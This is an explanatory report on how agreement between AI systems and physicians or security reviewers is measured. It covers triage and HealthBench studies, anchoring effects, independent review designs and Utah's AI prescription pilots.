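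The physicians also gave both versions of each scenario the same level, even though one version contained much less information. They rated a patient with a sore throat and a mild fever level A with or without a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. ChatGPT Health always chose A when it had the negative test, but without it, it chose a more urgent level in 13 of 16 responses, sometimes explaining that the patient should be checked for strep.

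Across all non-urgent cases, the over-triage rate was 34% with test results and 95% without them. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable caution about missing information.

### The study's "anchoring" result

The anchoring effect that Ramaswamy and colleagues report is in ChatGPT Health's responses to patients' messages, not in physicians' responses to the AI. Half of the messages included a false reassurance, such as a friend saying "it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. In edge cases, these comments increased the share of answers that differed from the AI's usual one, from 3.3% to 13.3%.

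The abstract emphasises shifts towards less urgent care, but only 21 of the 40 shifts went that way. Thirty-two of the 40 occurred with a misleading comment, and 30 of those stayed within the accepted levels. There was no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases. These results don't show how physicians would change their ratings after seeing the AI's.

### Tests of later models

A referee also objected that real patients would not write messages like these, and that making a chatbot choose one letter might hide the conditions it would normally attach to its advice. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the 15 extra variations of each, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had an AI rewrite each vignette in a patient's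 voice, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency were unchanged.

| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's voice | One letter only | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50% |

The 17% does not prove that newer models are safer than ChatGPT Health, which missed one of the same four vignettes (25%) when they were presented without variations.

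Two AI judges scored the free-text answers by converting each into a letter. For the patient's-voice messages, they gave a C to every answer they counted as under-triage. But in the two cases without test results, the models typically told the patient to get care the same day, and to go to the emergency department if particular warning signs were present. The scale has no level for same-day care, which is more urgent than C (24 to 48 hours) but less urgent than D, so the judges had to choose a letter that didn't quite fit.

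In a separate experiment on an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The answer format can therefore change the result in either direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

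They also asked a physician to review 24 free-text answers without seeing the judges' scores. The physician then looked again at the 15 most contested answers and chose a level within the original study's accepted range for only 6. This sample was deliberately difficult, and one physician's opinion does not prove that a panel of three was wrong, but the result suggests that the panel's high kappa overstates how much other physicians would agree with its answers.

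A more lenient reference standard can raise an AI's measured error rate. The reviewing physician considered C appropriate for the asthma case without test results. Moving that case out of the emergency group lowers ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate to 38%, as shown in the second row of the earlier table. But the physician also considered C appropriate for the diabetic case without test results, which ChatGPT Health had sent to the emergency department every time. Moving both cases would raise the rate to 56%, because it would also remove 16 correct answers from the emergency group.

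Neither study covers OpenAI's current product, Health in ChatGPT, which the company released to users in the United States in July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested several companies' underlying models, not ChatGPT Health.

### What a panel of physicians adds

Researchers often use several physicians so that one person's mistake does not become the correct answer. For example, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* counted an AI as correct if it agreed with at least two of three physicians. ChatGPT 4.0 met that standard for 28 of 37 emergency patients.

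Suppose the question is whether a patient needs emergency care now. Each physician is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are unrelated. The AI's true error rate is 10%, but its measured error rate depends on the size of the panel:

| Reference standard | How often the standard is right | Measured AI error |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 80% | 26% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 18% |
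| Majority of five | 94% | 15% |

If all five physicians make the same mistakes, the AI's measured error rate will still be 26%.

An AI's measured agreement with physicians could also change greatly if a second panel judged the same cases. Suppose the AI and the second panel each disagree with the first panel on 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If these are the same 30 cases, the AI agrees with the second panel on all 100. If the two sets of 30 don't overlap, it agrees with the second panel on only 40. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite the same range, 40% to 100%, from earlier work on reference standards that are 70% reproducible.

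### Physicians grading AI answers in HealthBench

OpenAI built its HealthBench test with the help of 262 physicians. The test contains 5,000 health conversations, and an AI has to write the next reply in each. A grader model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether the reply meets criteria written by physicians, such as telling someone with emergency symptoms to get help immediately. Because the grader is also an AI, OpenAI compared its judgments with those of physicians who had judged the same replies.

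Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts, each either "met" or "not met". At least two physicians had judged each combination of reply and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. The disagreement rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context.

Because 77% of verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36. The same figures imply that when one physician said a reply had failed a criterion, a second agreed only about half of the time, even though these verdicts matter most for finding bad advice.

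Removing the verdicts of seven outlier physicians reduced disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a few unusually strict or lenient raters do not explain it. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13% of cases without these problems. Disagreement was also 13% where the only uncertainty was medical.

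Clearer test cases might reduce disagreement, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same reply twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

#### A grader that matches physicians

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.71, while physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always answering "met".

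This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could replace one of two physicians without reducing agreement much, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct. If physicians' errors are unrelated, agreement of 77.5% implies each is right about 87% of the time. When two physicians disagree, the grader matches one of them whichever answer it gives, so a match in those cases is weak evidence that it is accurate.

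An AI grader can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other, because it is more consistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which the reliability score was 0.47 between a panel of AI models and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a developer averages thousands of verdicts, so an imperfect grader may still distinguish a good AI from a bad one. Averaging does not remove a preference that the grader shares with the physicians, such as a preference for longer replies.

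Newer tests still depend on physicians' judgments. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as having 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers 2,500 Chinese cases and uses two AI graders, one developed with physician supervision. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tested triage tools for patients, concludes that AI graders may be useful for screening but need checking against clinicians and should not replace them.

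### A comparison from AI safety research

Researchers choosing between proposals for future work have less evidence to rely on than physicians, who can consult guidelines and see what happens to their patients. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. The study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

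Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The final test includes only strong-confidence preferences after discussion where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

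This left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts agree with the chosen answers in these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those answers 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate is about 50% to 70%, so the model may be only slightly better than chance.

The ChatGPT Health study kept its ambiguous cases and accepted two answers for them, whereas TASTE removed most of its ambiguous cases. The 77% therefore describes how often experts agree when one proposal seems clearly better, rather than in general. The chosen answers are also imperfect. If they are as accurate as the other researchers' preferences, and the errors are unrelated, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect AI would then score 87%, and Fable 5's 60% would imply a true accuracy of about 64%.

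Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading could fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and later experiments might settle some of those. In another 21%, they valued importance, novelty and practicality differently, and there may be no correct answer for an AI to match.

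## Ways to keep the human check independent

Physicians can write the answers for a test without seeing the AI's answers, but reviewers of real findings start from the AI's report, so the developer has to plan how to keep their judgments independent.

### Rating before seeing the AI's rating

The simplest change is to hide the AI's severity rating until the reviewer has recorded her own. She reads the technical details, reproduces the flaw and enters a rating that she cannot edit later. She then sees the AI's rating and, if it changes her mind, enters a second rating of her own. The developer calculates agreement from the first ratings but sends maintainers the final ones, so maintainers still benefit from anything the AI noticed.

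Warning reviewers about anchoring would take less effort, but it doesn't seem to work well. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts to mark which of 13 topics appeared in school principals' improvement plans. Each analyst worked on some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them.

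| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

By the formula for adopted ratings, the analysts adopted the AI's answer in about 41% of cases without the warning and 37% with it. The study was small, and every analyst started with the plans that had no AI suggestions, so practice may explain part of the increase. Akter and colleagues also found no significant change in how often each topic came up, and concluded that analysts were not relying on the AI too heavily. But analysts could use a topic just as often as before and still follow the AI in choosing which paragraphs to assign it to.

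*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* by computer scientist Laura Dietz describes rubber-stamping, in which people approve an AI's labels without real scrutiny. She thinks this gets worse when they are overworked or short of time. She cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people saw the system's assessment before confirming or changing it, which is the usual order of work. They usually agreed with the system even when it was wrong. If a developer uses corrections made this way to improve the AI, the AI learns from ratings that it influenced.

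If the reviewer gives her own rating before seeing the AI's, the AI's rating cannot anchor her first answer. Once she sees it, she might correct a mistake, or she might defend her first answer because she has already committed to it. The developer can find out by sending a sample of the changed ratings to someone who does not know which rating came first.

Dietz considers independent grading safer than correcting the AI, but sees drawbacks in it too. People find it hard to sum up a long answer in one score, and they get no help. They overlook things, interpret the instructions differently and change their criteria as they go, because some criteria occur to them only when they see a particular answer. The work is also slow and tedious enough that many lose interest. The resulting test set contains people's biases as well as their random errors. She prefers to have experts decide which pieces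 of information matter and let an AI search for them.

Severity reviewers could answer the eight CVSS questions before they see the AI's answers. That would show which question caused a disagreement, although the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed often disagreed on individual questions.

Blind rating adds little work to each review, but the developer has to remove the severity from titles and descriptions, and mix findings of different severity so that reviewers can't guess it. The published agreement rate will probably fall, which may be the main reason for a company to avoid blind rating.

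### A second reviewer for some findings

Even with blind ratings, a developer cannot tell whether disagreements come from the AI's errors or the reviewers'. It helps to give a random subset of findings to a second reviewer who sees neither the AI's rating nor the first reviewer's. Suppose the two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 findings, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the other three severity bands, each reviewer is right about 89% of the time (84% to 94% allowing for the margin). An AI that does not share their errors can then be expected to agree with either reviewer at most about 89% of the time, even if it is always right.

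The second reviewer also has to be blind to the AI's suggestions. In the school study, analysts agreed more when both had seen those suggestions, and Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can make the labels look better than they are. The second reviewer should ideally come from a different firm, because colleagues may have learned the same habits.

One hundred extra reviews would have added less than 2% to the 6,376 that Anthropic's firms had completed by November. A developer could save more time by giving the second reviewer the first one's working demonstration, but the second reviewer would then miss anything the first had missed, much like a nurse who rates a patient from another nurse's notes.

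### Random samples that include dismissed findings

Drawing a random sample from each severity level avoids the bias of reviewing mainly the findings that look most serious. The developer can still review most of the critical findings, as long as the calculation weights each level by its share of all candidates. The sample should also include reports that an AI filter rejected before any person saw them.

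Random sampling requires many reviews when serious mistakes are rare. As of May, Claude had rated 16,817 candidates medium or low. If reviewers had checked 300 of these at random and found none that deserved a high or critical rating, the true share could still have been as high as about 1%, or nearly 170 serious flaws. They would also have spent most of those reviews on trivial bugs while more urgent reports waited.

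### Planted cases with known answers

A developer can measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing in cases with known answers and giving some of them a deliberately wrong AI rating. Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists this way using mammograms. If reviewers accept 10 of 40 wrong ratings, the estimated acceptance rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%.

If reviewers accept wrong AI ratings in 10 of 40 cases, other reviewers should rate the same cases without seeing any AI rating. If the second group gives the same wrong answer in 4 of the 40, those cases were probably difficult, and only the other 6 acceptances suggest that the AI rating influenced the first reviewers.

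Planted flaws can also show what the AI misses, which no sample of its reports can reveal. For example, a developer can run the AI on an old version of a program with a known vulnerability and check whether the AI reports it. However, the AI may have learned about a famous flaw in training, and reviewers may recognise it too.

Reliable answers are harder to find for a bug's severity than for its existence. One source is FIRST's worked examples. Another is a set of flaws that several experts independently rated the same way, though these will mostly be easy cases. The developer must also make sure no planted rating reaches a maintainer. Reviewers who know an audit is under way may take more care than usual, which would make the results look better than their everyday work.

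### Panels for disputed cases

When blind ratings differ, a panel can discuss the case and settle on one answer. The first stage of the school study gives some idea of what discussion adds. The analysts worked in pairs to list the topics in 11 plans. The pair without AI help listed 15 topics, while the pairs who had seen the AI's list of 8 topics listed 8 and 11. All six then met for an hour and agreed on 13 topics, five of which were missing from the AI's list. They dropped two of the AI's topics for being too broad.

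With only two people in each pair, individual differences could explain the results. Still, the results suggest that a panel should include people who have not seen the AI's answer. Discussion does not always help. In TASTE, it did not raise overall agreement between AI safety researchers.

Panels take up several experts' time, so developers tend to use them only for cases where the reviewer rejected the AI's answer. This can inflate the agreement rate, because the panel can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. To prevent this, the panel should also judge a random sample of cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, without knowing which rating came from the AI.

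### Tests that replace judgment

Running an attack can prove that a bug exists and show part of how severe it is, which leaves less to opinion. For example, the attacker needs no privileges if the attack works from an account with no special access, and no user interaction is needed if it works when nobody clicks on anything.

Testing is much less useful for deciding how much the bug matters. The analysts who built a working attack on runC still disagreed with other organisations about two of its CVSS answers, and curl's maintainers found that most of the real bugs Claude reported were not vulnerabilities. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because someone more skilled might succeed. Building an attack can take an expert far longer than giving a rating, so this method suits findings where a wrong rating would have serious consequences.

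### Replacing the reviewer with another AI

AI judges can be anchored too, which matters because a developer short of reviewers might ask a second AI to check the first one's ratings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the models also saw a note saying that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers had chosen that score at random, always below the pass mark of 4.

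Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped the most, by 0.71 points, and it passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. The average drop was 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for the other kinds of task. The smaller drop for code review is mildly encouraging for software security, but there were only five code review texts, and the models are much older than today's best.

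In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 classified commercial messages that people had already labelled. An older system had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these when it didn't see the older system's label and 11% when it did. The researchers also showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels for messages that the older system had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly on its own, but it changed 17 of those answers to match the wrong label.

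Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages. On a summary-scoring task, the same kind of warning did not reduce the drop, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores where possible.

Rating the same finding twice, once with an earlier rating shown and once without, is easier with an AI than with a person because the model keeps no memory of the first attempt. But hiding the rating does not make two models independent if they learned the same misconceptions in training.

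### Measuring influence with 200 findings

A developer can run a small experiment to measure how much the AI's rating influences reviewers. From a set of 200 findings, the developer randomly assigns 100 to blind review and shows reviewers the AI's rating first for the other 100. The developer should randomize separately within each severity level, because agreement may be lower for critical findings. Every reviewer should handle findings from both groups, so that one strict reviewer does not distort the comparison.

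The difference between the two agreement rates estimates the influence of seeing the rating. With 100 findings in each group, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(b(1 − b)/100 + s(1 − s)/100)

where b is the agreement rate when reviewers are blind and s is the rate when they see the AI's rating. The table gives three possible results for a programme with 88% agreement in the group that sees it.

| Blind agreement | Agreement with the rating shown | Difference (percentage points) | Margin of error | Estimated share adopted |
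|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 18 | ±11 | 60% |
| 80% | 88% | 8 | ±10 | 40% |
| 85% | 88% | 3 | ±9 | 20% |

In the first row, the AI's rating clearly influences reviewers, who could be adopting anywhere from about 26% to 78% of its ratings. In the second row, the best estimate is that reviewers adopt 40% of ratings, but the result is also compatible with no influence. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many findings, or 800.

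Even if the comparison is inconclusive, the blind group provides an agreement rate that the AI's rating has not inflated. A rate of 70% from 100 blind reviews has a margin of error of 9 points. The experiment also adds little work, because reviewers would have examined the 200 findings anyway and can see the AI's rating once they have recorded their own. A panel would still have to judge the disputed findings to determine whether the AI's influence makes ratings better or worse.

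### How much agreement justifies less review

Anthropic has said that it may eventually relax its requirement for human review. Utah already has a procedure for doing this in medicine. The state temporarily exempts companies from some licensing rules so they can test AI services, and at least three of its agreements with them reduce physicians' involvement in stages. Under the most recent to start, an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The two earlier agreements cover prescription renewals, by Doctronic for nearly 200 common drugs and by Legion for psychiatric drugs.

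| Company | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Sample each week | No figure reported |

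Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne. If most patients would get one of a few creams anyway, an AI could often match clinicians without much skill. It also matters whether the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, and the company's figure does not show this.

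#### The figure behind the first pilot

The case for Doctronic's pilot included a figure for how often its AI agreed with clinicians. The company's proposal, attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 online urgent-care appointments in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. When Utah announced the pilot in January, Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% match among its key points.

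The study did not test prescription renewals, and its authors included both of Doctronic's chief executives. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, but a gap this large suggests that the standard for matching treatment plans was fairly loose. The state also had medical professionals review the proposal rather than relying on this figure alone. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must also provide a version of the product that officials can try to break, and companies using generative AI must list the test cases from their own attempts to break it.

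#### What the checks have to show

Doctronic's agreement includes the rate at which physicians agree with the AI among its first-stage benchmarks but sets no pass mark. The company must report this rate separately for renewals the AI approves and those it denies, so the state also learns about the denials. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next stage and that each disagreement gets a score for medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* put the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

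Scoring disagreements by risk is more informative than counting them, because one dangerous renewal matters more than ten unnecessary referrals. But it misses any dangerous renewal that the physician also approved.

The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. With four disagreements in 250, the true disagreement rate could still be about 4%.

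Doctronic's early results suggest that these targets may be too high for independent physicians to meet. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician supported the AI in 97% of cases.

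The second physician therefore disagreed with the first in about 6 of every 100 recommended renewals. If physicians differ that often, even a perfect AI would be unlikely to reach 98% agreement with one of them, unless the cases were easier or the physicians followed the AI. The 97% figure is also biased because the second physicians saw only disagreements. If they had also checked the 91% and questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the recommendations.

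The physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's clinical decisions not to renew and considered the rest too cautious. If that rate holds for everything the AI did not approve, overall agreement was about 85%. Utah has begun its own independent review. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it would check 10% of cases in the second stage, although its agreement with the state calls for physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients.

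#### Objections from physicians and campaigners

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) then wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It warned that physicians may trust the AI too much and asked for independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

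A fairer test of whether review can be reduced would compare the AI with a second physician. Two physicians would decide a random set of requests without seeing the AI's decision or each other's. If the AI disagreed with them no more often than they disagreed with each other, and its disagreements were no more dangerous, having one physician check every request might add little. The state would still need to follow up with patients, because the AI and both physicians could overlook the same drug interaction.

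Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 1,250, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. Later checks may also take time to detect a problem. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The physician who checks the sample would still have to notice the mistake.
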